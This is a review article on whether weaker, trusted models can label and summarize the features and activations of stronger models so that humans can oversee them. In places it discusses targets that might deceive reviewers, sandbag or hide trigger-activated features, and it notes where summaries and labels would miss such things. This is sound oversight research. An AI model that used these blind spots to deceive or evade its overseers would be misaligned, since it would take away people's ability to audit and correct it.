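# Using weaker, trusted models to summarize the internals of stronger models

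## What is being proposed, and what problem is it meant to solve?

AI safety researchers have proposed using a weaker, trusted model to summarize the internals of a stronger one. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, can now break a large language model into millions of parts, far more than people can read. Under the proposal, a second model, the summarizer, reads the parts of the strong model, the target model, and writes a short account of them for a human reviewer. The difference in general ability between the two models is called the capability gap. Overseers would deliberately choose a summarizer weaker than the target because they find a weaker model easier to trust.

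Reviewers want to examine a model's internals because its outputs can mislead. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 post about an early attempt to automate this work, points out that a model's outputs might not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists the tasks of oversight as auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Each of these tasks ends with a person having to make a decision.

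### Activations, features and circuits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Anyone with access to the model can print out an activation, but nobody can tell what it means by reading the numbers.

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to a recognizable pattern or concept. For example, one unit might go up at every full stop and stay near zero elsewhere. Someone who reads a couple of dozen passages where the unit is high might label it "full stops". That label is correct, but it doesn't describe what the feature does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron (a single unit of the network) that responds to full stops could make the next word start with a capital letter, or it could add one to a count of sentences.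 To find out which, researchers have to trace the later features that it influences. A circuit is a set of features, together with the causal links between them, that produces a behaviour.

Real neurons are less obliging than this one. Many respond to several unrelated things, because a network packs in more features than it has neurons. To pull the features apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

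a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here a is the activation, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token. Training pushes nearly all of the f's to zero, so that a handful of features accounts for any one activation. Training does not label the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says the labels are added later by inspection, which is most of the work.

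### The reading problem

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, Barez writes that researchers at Anthropic have extracted millions of features from a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. If a person spent one minute on each of 10 million features, a round figure, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or about 83 working years of 2,000 hours. In a minute, a person could glance at some passages and write down a guess, but would not have time to test it.

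A rich laboratory could assign a hundred people to the labeling and finish in ten months. The resulting 10 million labels, at ten words each, would total 100 million words, which would take one person more than three working years to read at 250 words a minute. Even if the labels were free and perfect, most of the problem would remain, because someone or something would still have to condense them.

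The dictionary is also fixed, while the model produces new activations with every token. Jacob Steinhardt of the research organization Transluce writes in his essay *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding* that a single collection of transcripts from AI agents can contain 400 million tokens. Circuits add still more to examine, since 10 million features form about 50 trillion possible pairs, and someone has to find the tiny share that matter to any given behaviour.

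The numbers may be less bad than they look if features can be reviewed in groups. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the aims of the field, Olah (2023) observes that features often come in families that vary along some simple quantity. Vision models have families of detectors that differ only in orientation or hue, and some language models seem to have a separate neuron for each combination of token and language. Such structure might keep a large network understandable, as it does a large database. If the 10 million features fell into 10,000 families, a first pass at a minute per family would take 167 hours, about a month's work. But Olah also says that superposition, the packing of many features into few neurons, had made such structure much harder to find in language models than in vision models. Reviewing by family could also miss an unusual feature that resembles the rest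 of its family, and that may be the feature an auditor most needs to see.

### The chain from internals to reviewer

In the proposed method, interpretability tools first extract material from the target model, such as features, the activations on a particular text, or a circuit. The trusted model labels the pieces, typically by reading the passages on which each one is most active. It then condenses the labels, activations or circuit connections into a summary relevant to the reviewer's question. The reviewer receives this summary with each statement linked to the labels that support it, and each label linked to the passages and measurements on which it is based.

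Without the links to the evidence, a reviewer would have little way to check the summary. A 400-word summary of 10 million features has one word for every 25,000 features, so no one can check it by rereading everything. But at a minute per link, a reviewer can follow sixty links in an hour and see whether the evidence supports the text. This will catch false statements, but it is much weaker against omissions, because no link leads to a feature that the summarizer left out.

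Barez gives an example of what a reader might receive. A patient has a cough, feels out of breath and has just taken a long flight. The target model suggests a lung infection and antibiotics, and the doctor asks why. The system reports that features for lung infection were strongly active, while those for air travel and jet lag were completely inactive. Barez takes jet lag to be the neglected alternative. Many doctors would sooner think of a blood clot in the lung, a known risk of long flights. They would think of it because the air travel features were inactive, and the jet lag interpretation would not help them much. This is a small argument for keeping the evidence available to reviewers.

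The model that writes the summaries must be trusted, meaning that its overseers have grounds to believe it will not deliberately mislead them, often because it is too weak to do so well. Deciding what counts as good grounds is difficult. The idea comes from research on monitoring strong models with weaker ones, where overseers may prefer a less capable model to one whose intentions they doubt. Trust in this sense covers only deliberate deception, so a trusted model can still misread a feature or fill a gap with a confabulation, a plausible statement that the internals do not support. A weak model will presumably make such errors more often than a strong one.

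### The alternatives

People could analyse a model's internals without an AI summarizer, and Olah would prefer interpretability to rest purely on human analysis if that is at all possible. This is partly a matter of taste, and he compares AI-automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no human can follow. His weightier reason is that anyone who uses AI to audit AI must ask whether to trust the auditor. He does not think this objection is insurmountable, but he expects many of the ways around it to make the failures of interpretability more correlated with those of other safety methods. For example, if behavioural tests and the reading of internals both depend on the same AI assistant, a bad assistant would compromise both. He leaves room for a middle way in which AI speeds up the research and people still verify the important parts. A weak summarizer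 that links to the evidence could be one form of this.

A second option is a summarizer stronger than the target, which is how automated labelling of language models began. In the experiment behind the OpenAI post, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a far weaker model, and scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Average scores rose with the ability of the explainer, which suggests that a weak one would write worse labels. Even GPT-4 did worse than people, and the vast majority of its labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got a label that scored 0.8 or more. The larger difficulty is that a laboratory has no stronger model to summarize its most capable one, and if it did, that model would need an audit more urgently than the target.

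The target could also explain itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports evidence of privileged access, the advantage a model may have in explaining itself because it shares the weights and representations being explained. Qwen models explained themselves better than they explained Llama models, and Llama models explained themselves better than they explained Qwen models, although Qwen was the stronger explainer overall. This evidence counts against using any outside summarizer, weak or strong. Natural language autoencoders come close to self-explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into English and one that turns the English back into an activation. Both start as copies of the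 target, so there is hardly any capability gap between them and the target. However, if the worry is that the target deceives people, its account of itself should not be taken on trust. Barez adds that even the reasoning models write out before they answer is an unreliable guide to what happens inside them.

The choice among these arrangements depends on how much information about the internals fails to reach the reviewer, and on who must be trusted. People working alone don't have to trust any AI, but they miss nearly all of the information because they never get to it. A stronger summarizer, or the target itself, would probably lose less information but require more trust. Using a weak summarizer is a bet that it will require much less trust while keeping the loss of information tolerable.

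Information can be lost as early as the first step, when a model's components are labeled. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes a test at MIT in which agents built from language models examined artificial functions whose correct descriptions the researchers already knew. One function was a made-up neuron for "ground transportation". In Gordon's illustration, an agent tests words on this neuron and concludes that it selects for road transportation and not for air or sea travel, a plausible description that omits trains. The agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. A summary based on such labels includes their errors and loses more information when it condenses them.

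### Who has suggested it, and how far it has got

Steinhardt's essay comes closest to the full proposal. It calls for specialized assistants that help people oversee other AI systems and that need to be superhuman only at this task. It argues against waiting for general-purpose chatbots to become good enough, because by then the systems that need oversight would be equally capable. Its best evidence is a model fine-tuned from Llama-8B to describe what makes neurons fire. This model outperformed GPT-4, which was probably more than ten times its size. Such training is feasible because a description can be checked by how well it predicts the neuron's activity. The check is imperfect because another language model turns the description into predictions, and the model being trained can learn to write descriptions that suit the predicting model.

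The essay favors smaller overseers mostly because they would let groups that can't build frontier models still do good oversight. A reply in the discussion below it, apparently by Steinhardt, adds the safety argument that overseers with far fewer parameters than frontier systems are less likely to have "weird emergent properties". This is weak support for calling the overseers "trusted", and the reply offers it only as one reason for optimism.

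Steinhardt's recent talk *Oversight Foundation Models* (2026) again described assistants that understand other models and report back to people in terms they can act on. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets out how to build one. Researchers would collect descriptions of experiments from machine-learning papers and prompt an existing AI model to turn them into about 100,000 small programs, each an experiment on the target model. They would then run each program with about 10,000 different inputs and train the oversight assistant to predict the results. This would produce about a trillion tokens, which would suit a model with tens of billions of parameters. If someone asked whether the target sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms when tested, the assistant would turn the question into code and produce cases that fit, and a person would run the code to check them.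 Rerunning an experiment gives the reviewer better evidence than a link because the result does not depend on the assistant's word. The plan still uses stronger models, since the sample programs call on Claude Opus 4.8, a large general-purpose model, to write the test tasks. None of this is more than a plan so far, and Transluce says that parts of it, such as how to generate good inputs, still carry risk.

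Barez's agenda similarly goes from a plain-language question to an explanation that a domain expert can use, and then to a correction of the target. Barez judges an explanation by whether it lets the expert notice that something is wrong, and describes the agenda as "not a finished system". Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, says that AI agents now run interpretability experiments when instructed to, and that in 2025 the bottleneck became reviewing and trusting those agents.

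No published study seems to have tested the whole process, in which a weaker, trusted model summarizes a stronger model's internals and a reviewer uses the summary to make a decision. Researchers have mostly tested the steps separately, often using an explainer at least as capable as the model it explains, as when GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons.

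## How well can a smaller model label a larger model's features?

Researchers have tested labelling more than any other step. The model that writes the labels, usually called the explainer, reads passages of text with numbers attached and guesses what the passages have in common. It never looks inside the target model. Most of this work is ordinary reading, so a small model could plausibly do it for a large one.

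### From passages to a label

The standard method comes from OpenAI's 2023 study, in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the steps. OpenAI's researchers ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token. For each neuron, they picked the 20 passages on which it fired most strongly. They then gave GPT-4 these passages, along with the activation on each token, and it produced a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to.

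*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how labels go wrong, gives two easy cases. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is about mathematics. One that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is about spelling mistakes, which an explainer would miss if it looked only for a shared topic.

Showing the explainer only the passages where a feature fires most strongly can mislead it. A feature might fire most strongly on calculus textbooks and more weakly on any page with a number, and the top 20 passages would all be about calculus. Kim and colleagues therefore take their 20 passages from the whole range, five from each of four bands of activation strength. Random passages would be worse, because most neurons fire rarely and nearly all the activations shown to the explainer would be zero.

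An explainer also can't name anything that the passages don't show. Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar method, Summarize and Score, whose inventors tested it on artificial units with known descriptions. It recovered 88% of the descriptions, but only about 67% when they restricted the pool of texts or added a lot of noise to the units. Even the 88% may overstate the method's accuracy, since the pool came from the same dataset as the units. In an extreme case, a feature might respond to a secret trigger phrase that appears in none of the 50,000 passages, and GPT-4 would then label it no better than a model a hundredth of its size.

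### Testing the label

A label is a guess, and researchers test it on text that the explainer has not seen. In simulation scoring, another model, the simulator, receives the label and a fresh passage and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

ρ = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Here sᵢ is the predicted activation on token i, aᵢ is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages. A score of 1 means that the predicted activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and a score of 0 means that the label is no help. For example, if a neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the score is 0.875, even though the simulator missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron fired. A label can therefore score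 well if it covers a neuron's strong activations but ignores its weaker ones.

Nor does a good correlation show that the label captures what the neuron does to the model's output. For that, the OpenAI researchers had a second test, ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how far the target's predictions of the next token shifted. They then did the same with the neuron stuck at its average value, and compared the two:

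score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with average activation)

If the simulated activations shift the output by 0.02 and the average shifts it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. This score takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

In detection scoring, a model called the scorer reads a feature's label and a mixed set of passages, then predicts which passages the feature fires on. This takes less compute than simulation because the scorer gives one yes or no per passage instead of a number for every token. Kim and colleagues take the method from a pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built at the research group EleutherAI and described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

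Suppose a feature fires on complaints about late deliveries, and an explainer labels it "online shopping". A scorer uses the label to predict whether the feature fires on each of 100 passages, made up of 50 on which it does fire and 50 random ones. The scorer predicts firing on 45 of the first 50 and 4 of the random ones, so it is right about 45 + 46 = 91 passages. The label's score of 0.91 looks excellent next to the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the label mentions neither the complaint nor the delay. If the random passages are replaced with 50 about online shopping on which the feature does not fire, the scorer predicts firing on 40 of them. It is then right about only 45 + 10 = 55 passages, and the same label scores 0.55.

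Kim and colleagues, like most researchers, pick the non-activating passages at random, and a vague label can score very well against random text. This matters for a weak explainer, which will probably lean towards vague labels. Atkinson and Feucht relay a complaint from Huang and colleagues that many of the best-scoring labels are extremely vague. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in something with exact rules, such as a programming language, but reviewers who can't program would struggle to use them.

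Two other scores measure some of what detection misses. In fuzz scoring, the scorer receives a passage with certain tokens marked and has to judge whether the feature fired on those tokens. A label that scores well on detection but badly on fuzz probably describes the topic but not the particular words. Embedding scoring needs no scorer, because a program converts the label and the passages into vectors and measures how reliably the label is closer to the activating passages than to the others.

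Simulation, detection and fuzzing all need a language model as judge, so overseers who want a fully trusted pipeline need trusted models that are capable enough both to write labels and to score them. In the 2023 study, larger simulators made better predictions but still fell short of human performance. The researchers also worried that an explainer might write labels that a simulator could use but people could not understand. They checked whether people preferred the higher-scoring labels and found that they did.

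### What the size of the explainer has been worth

In the 2023 study, the stronger model explained the weaker one, which is the reverse of the proposal. The researchers used GPT-4 to explain a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Atkinson and Feucht give an outside estimate of about 1.75 trillion parameters for GPT-4. If that estimate is right, GPT-4 was more than a thousand times the size of the model it explained.

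The researchers also varied the sizes of the two models and found that labels improved slowly as the explainer grew, while scores fell sharply as the target grew. The scores probably fell because the larger models' neurons were harder to describe in a short phrase, or because the method was bad at finding the phrase. Either problem would affect an explainer of any size. GPT-4's own limits are an unlikely cause, since it was presumably much more capable than any of the models whose neurons it labelled, so the drop is weak evidence against using a smaller model to label a larger one's features.

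More encouragingly, explanations improve only slowly as the explainer gets larger, so a smaller explainer should do only slightly worse. But this result comes from explaining GPT-2, an easy target because it has learned very little that GPT-4 has not. Explainer size could matter much more when the target has learned more than the explainer.

Changing what was labeled raised scores much more than any change of explainer reported in the study. In one layer of GPT-2, the average neuron scored 0.147. The researchers then looked for directions in the same layer that would be easier to explain. Starting from a random direction, they alternated between writing a label and adjusting the direction to fit it better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. Some of the gain is circular, since the researchers tuned the directions to the score, and the network itself may not use them.

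Sparse autoencoders, which are trained without using the labels, also change what the explainer has to label. Paulo and colleagues tested their pipeline on the features of autoencoders trained on two open-weight models, and found the features much more interpretable than neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons. Their main results are about the units and the scoring, and don't settle how the explainer's size matters. One of their five new scores uses intervention to test whether a label accounts for what happens when someone changes the feature. With it, they could explain some features that the existing methods missed.

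Transluce's 2024 explainer, a fine-tuned Llama-8B that outperformed GPT-4, is better evidence about the effect of model size. Transluce trained it specifically to write labels and trained a second model as a simulator. For each neuron, the explainer wrote several candidate labels, and the pipeline kept the one that let the simulator predict the activations best.

Repeated attempts can make up for a good deal of missing ability. If a small model writes a good label one time in five, ten independent attempts will include at least one good label about 89% of the time. But the attempts aren't independent when the model lacks the concept. A model that has never encountered fibre bundles, a concept from geometry, will fail to write "fibre bundles" every time. Transluce found that a small, specialized explainer beat a large, general one, but this result doesn't test whether a small model can label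 concepts it lacks, because the explainer and the Llama model whose neurons it labelled both had 8 billion parameters.

### Why a weaker explainer may be enough, and when it is not

People can often recognize things they could not produce. Someone who could never draft a shipping contract can see that twenty passages all come from shipping contracts. Similarly, an explainer only has to identify what a set of passages have in common, not write the target's code or solve its equations. Most of those passages are text that people wrote for other people to read.

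A smaller model can also run experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that labels units in image models. It proposes an image, checks whether the unit fires, and uses the result to choose the next image. On artificial units with known descriptions, human judges marginally preferred MAIA's labels to labels people wrote with the same tools. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, which was not a weak model at the time, but experiments should help a weak model more, because it has more wrong guesses to correct. One of the experts who worked with Kim and colleagues asked for a similar tool that would let them type a sentence and see whether the feature fires.

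The argument fails when understanding the passages takes expertise. Suppose a feature fires whenever a proof swaps a limit and an integral without justifying the step. A mathematician would recognize this after a few examples. A weaker explainer given twenty such proofs would write "mathematical proofs", which is true and would score well against random text. More tries or experiments would not help much, since the explainer would have to generate the right hypothesis before testing it.

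The features that a weaker explainer labels worst may be the ones that matter most. The target model is more capable than the explainer, and that difference must show up somewhere in its features. Much of it may lie in how the target combines familiar concepts, in which case the explainer can still label the features well. But where the target uses concepts the explainer lacks, the explainer will do worst on the features that make the target stronger. People may also have no word for some concepts, and even a strong explainer could then do little more than list examples.

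The labels that researchers use are of mixed quality. Neuronpedia, a public website for features and their labels, hosts a feature from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled "clean and prepared processing". It would be hard to say which passages fit that label. Another feature, from its Qwen3-32B collection, is labelled "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, wrote both labels, though it is not clearly weaker than either target model. The second label might accurately describe a feature that mixes unrelated things, or the explainer might have missed what the passages had in common. It is impossible to tell which from the label alone, and two examples are too few to estimate the average quality of labels.

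### Whose fault is a bad label?

Kim and colleagues tried to separate these cases. They used 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma-2-9b, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Each feature has three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has a fuzz, a detection and an embedding score, which makes nine scores per feature. Llama also did the scoring. It has nearly eight times as many parameters as Gemma, and the other two models that wrote labels are probably more capable than Gemma too, so this study again has stronger models labeling a weaker one, the reverse of the proposal.

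To measure agreement, Kim and colleagues split the labels into phrases and group the phrases that mean roughly the same thing. A phrase counts fully if all three explainers wrote something like it, half if two did, and zero if only one did. If two explainers write "missing" and the third writes "court records", the feature scores one third. Kim and colleagues do not report how often the explainers disagreed across the whole set. They say only that explainers often contradict each other about the same feature, and give this as one reason for the study.

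Agreement among the explainers is a useful hint that a label is right, but not proof, since three language models can share a mistake. It can also help correct a person's judgment. For one feature, the explainers agreed on the label "missing". An expert found few matches for the pattern and marked the label as faulty, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it.

Three interpretability researchers used the system for about two hours each. They judged between 138 and 168 items by hand, spending up to about a minute on each. A classifier trained on those judgments sorted the remaining features.

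| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fit the feature | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Feature fires on nothing coherent | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels miss a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels miss a topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these counts, the explainers caused between 10% and 16% of the failures. Nearly all the others came from features that had no pattern to describe. This partly supports using a weak explainer. If no explainer can label close to half of the features, a stronger one has less to offer, and improving the autoencoder would help more.

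The exact numbers deserve little weight because the classifier produced almost all of them. Kim and colleagues checked the verdicts against a reference set of 233 features, which one of them compiled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all five categories equally, however rare. The experts' own judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29. The disagreement between the first expert's 70 and the second's 1,187 is about what one would expect from these scores. The broad order is more reliable because all three experts arrived at it. In the reference set, too, the label was at fault for only 27 of the 233 features.

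Kim and colleagues tested a rule that sorted the features using only automatic measurements, with no expert. The rule caught 10% of the features that fire on nothing coherent and passed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts caught between 67% and 87%. A stricter rule might have done better, since this one passed any label with an average score above 0.35, and guessing gets about 0.5. Researchers have also found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, produce features whose labels score well, so even a high average score can mislead.

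Some failures would remain even with a perfect explainer and a perfect score. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another fired only on "state". Each had a reasonable label, and the problem became clear only when an expert compared the two. The first feature fired on every "sta" word except "state", for no apparent reason. Someone who read its label would wrongly expect it to fire on "state".

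These results don't show how a weaker explainer would have done. It would presumably miss more patterns, so the numbers in the two rows for faulty labels would rise. It might also make the features look worse than they are, because when an explainer finds no pattern, the reviewer can't easily tell whether the feature has one. Even the experts, who spent about a minute on each feature, may have called some features incoherent because the pattern was hard to see.

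### Are the neurons of large models legible after all?

Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's 2023 study and is now at the company Goodfire, thinks this has happened on a very large scale. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons have one main function, even in very large models, and that researchers misread the evidence to the contrary. The blogger thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

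Cammarata rejects the view, which he once helped to spread, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) set out to undo this packing in a small, single-layer model. Cammarata thinks instead that a neuron starts with one concept and adds others that develop from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call it an arbitrary mixture. He also thinks that an image-model neuron that fired on both cats and cars, long the standard example of such a mixture, actually detects V shapes.

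His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B in which he counts neuron poles, apparently treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

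He also went back to GPT-2. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he had interpreted 1.7% of its neurons in 2023. Using modern AI tools, he now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a margin of error of around four points. The two figures are hard to compare because the standard changed. In 2023 a neuron counted if an automatic label predicted its activations well, whereas now it counts if a researcher and his tools judge that it has one main meaning. thezvi gives a similar warning about comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, which is also a different model.

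IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as saying that the work is interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look like mixtures to him. This is hard to settle by argument, because almost any list of things has something in common if the criteria are loose enough. A fair test would be whether the unifying description predicts new cases. The V-shape description does fairly well on this test, because the neuron also fires on pool tables and, as expected, does not fire on snail shells. Cammarata has not yet published that kind of evidence for language models at scale.

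If he is right, scores fell for larger targets in 2023 more because of the tools than because of the neurons. He also claims that larger models' neurons are easier to recognize because they are narrower, and that each neuron a researcher understands puts constraints on the others. A small explainer could therefore use the existing labels of a neuron's neighbours to help label it.

Cammarata's examples also show the difficulties a small explainer would face. He found a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and some web addresses encoded in Base64, which represents data as strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words. An explainer that could neither read Bengali nor decode Base64 would have described the neuron as responding to "pr", gibberish and a foreign language. That description would have been true, but it would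 have missed the "pr" words in the addresses. Another neuron responds to the righteous feeling of someone whose cheap purchase has turned out better than the expensive one. A weak explainer might label it "shopping". Cammarata says that calling a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it mixes several meanings, is often a claim more about the observer than the neuron. By that reasoning, a weaker observer will find more polysemantic neurons. His 90% figure is an estimate of what a specialist with modern AI tools can recognize, and nobody has published the figure for a small trusted model on the same neurons.

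Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. This would be a problem even if every label were correct. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A reviewer who read these two accurate labels would have no reason to look more closely.

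## Can a smaller model read a larger model's activations directly?

A label describes one feature, so even a set of accurate labels can miss what several features do together. An activation reader takes in the whole activation instead. It is a language model trained to describe activations, or answer questions about them, in words. A small, trusted reader would suit reviewers well because its output is in English, but nearly all the readers researchers have built are copies of the target model.

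### Why most readers are copies

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. To give an activation to a reader model, researchers put a placeholder token in that model's prompt and replace the token's embedding with the activation. The reader model then processes the activation as if it were an unfamiliar word.

If the reader and the target are different models, the target's activations may be the wrong size for the reader. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, is a list of 4,096 numbers, while one in Qwen3-4B, a smaller open model from Alibaba, is a list of 2,560. Even if the sizes matched, the reader would still have trouble, because each model learns its own directions for representing concepts during training, and the direction that represents France in one model might represent nothing in particular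 in the other.

A copy of the target avoids both difficulties. All of its layers read from and add to the same running vector, so an activation from a middle layer is already in roughly the format the copy uses. The copy still needs training, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained copy writes nonsense, having never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word.

One way to train the copy is to have it answer questions about the target's activations. Karvonen and colleagues call the result an activation oracle. Researchers collect activations from conversations where they already know the answer to some question, and train the oracle to produce that answer from the activations. In one training example, a user tells the target to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, then asks whether it has any thought-provoking ideas to discuss. The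 oracle has to answer how the assistant engages the user, and the right answer mentions paradoxes.

An oracle lets reviewers ask about what worries them, but it can also guess an answer from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles, rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10%. One oracle, asked to explain a target model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, invented a reason involving memorable brand names. The researchers' minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse.

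### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, the paired models that turn an activation into English and back again, need no questions. The first model in the pair, the verbalizer, receives an activation inside a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. The reconstructor is also a copy of the target, but it stops at the layer that the activation came from. Training reduces the average error of the round trip:

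L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the real activation, scaled to a length of 1, V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so L is the average squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. To make the number easier to interpret, researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

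In this formula, h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the rebuilt and real activations, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders that Anthropic trained for three of its Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

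A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the score can't be used to tell what that 30% contains. The score is an average over ordinary text, so information that the target represents in only one in a million passages would barely affect it.

Training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text cut off at random points and describes what a language model would need to track at the cut to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The pair then trains by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like those that led to small errors.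 The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

The loss does not require descriptions to be readable or true. Some early runs without the warm start began producing garbled text even as their scores rose, and the finished descriptions contain confabulations. But they can also contain information that is not in the text the target has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the target had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the target then ended the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, had the reconstructor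 turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the target's activation. The target switched to the new rhyme about half the time, so the reader had detected a plan, or at least something that influenced the rhyme.

Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, and the resulting autoencoder reads only one layer. Using it also takes a lot of compute, because it generates around 500 tokens of description per activation. A transcript of 10,000 tokens, which is about the practical limit, would produce 5 million tokens of description. At three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read them.

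The loss doesn't require the verbalizer to be a copy of the target, so a smaller model could take its place if it had some way to take in the target's activations. The reconstruction error would then give some idea of how much worse the smaller model's descriptions were.

### A smaller reader with an adapter

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a study by researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and elsewhere, is the main test of reading across models. It puts an adapter, a small trainable network, between the target model and the reader. When Qwen3-4B reads Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter first turns the 4,096 numbers of one activation into eight vectors of the length that Qwen uses. It then combines these into 64 "soft tokens", vectors that take the place of words in Qwen's prompt but need not match any real word. The adapter has about 241 million parameters, about 6% as many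 as the reader.

Training has two stages. In the first, the reader stays frozen and only the adapter learns. The target reads a short text, the adapter translates the activation at some token, and the reader has to reproduce the text up to that token. In the second stage, the reader gets the soft tokens and a question, such as what a person's profession was, but never the text itself. The adapter now trains together with a small set of extra weights on the reader, known as a LoRA. The researchers used about 469,000 texts for the first stage and 951,000 question-answer pairs for the second. Both stages minimize the same kind of loss:

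loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yⱼ | z, x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the correct answer, z is the set of soft tokens, and x is the question. The loss is low when the reader gives each correct token a high probability.

To see how much the reader's size matters, the researchers had four Qwen3 models read the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The table's word overlap score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the reader's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the reader produced. BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. Better readers have lower loss and higher scores on the other two measures.

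| Reader | Validation loss | Word overlap (F1) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.250 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.294 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.309 | 0.388 |

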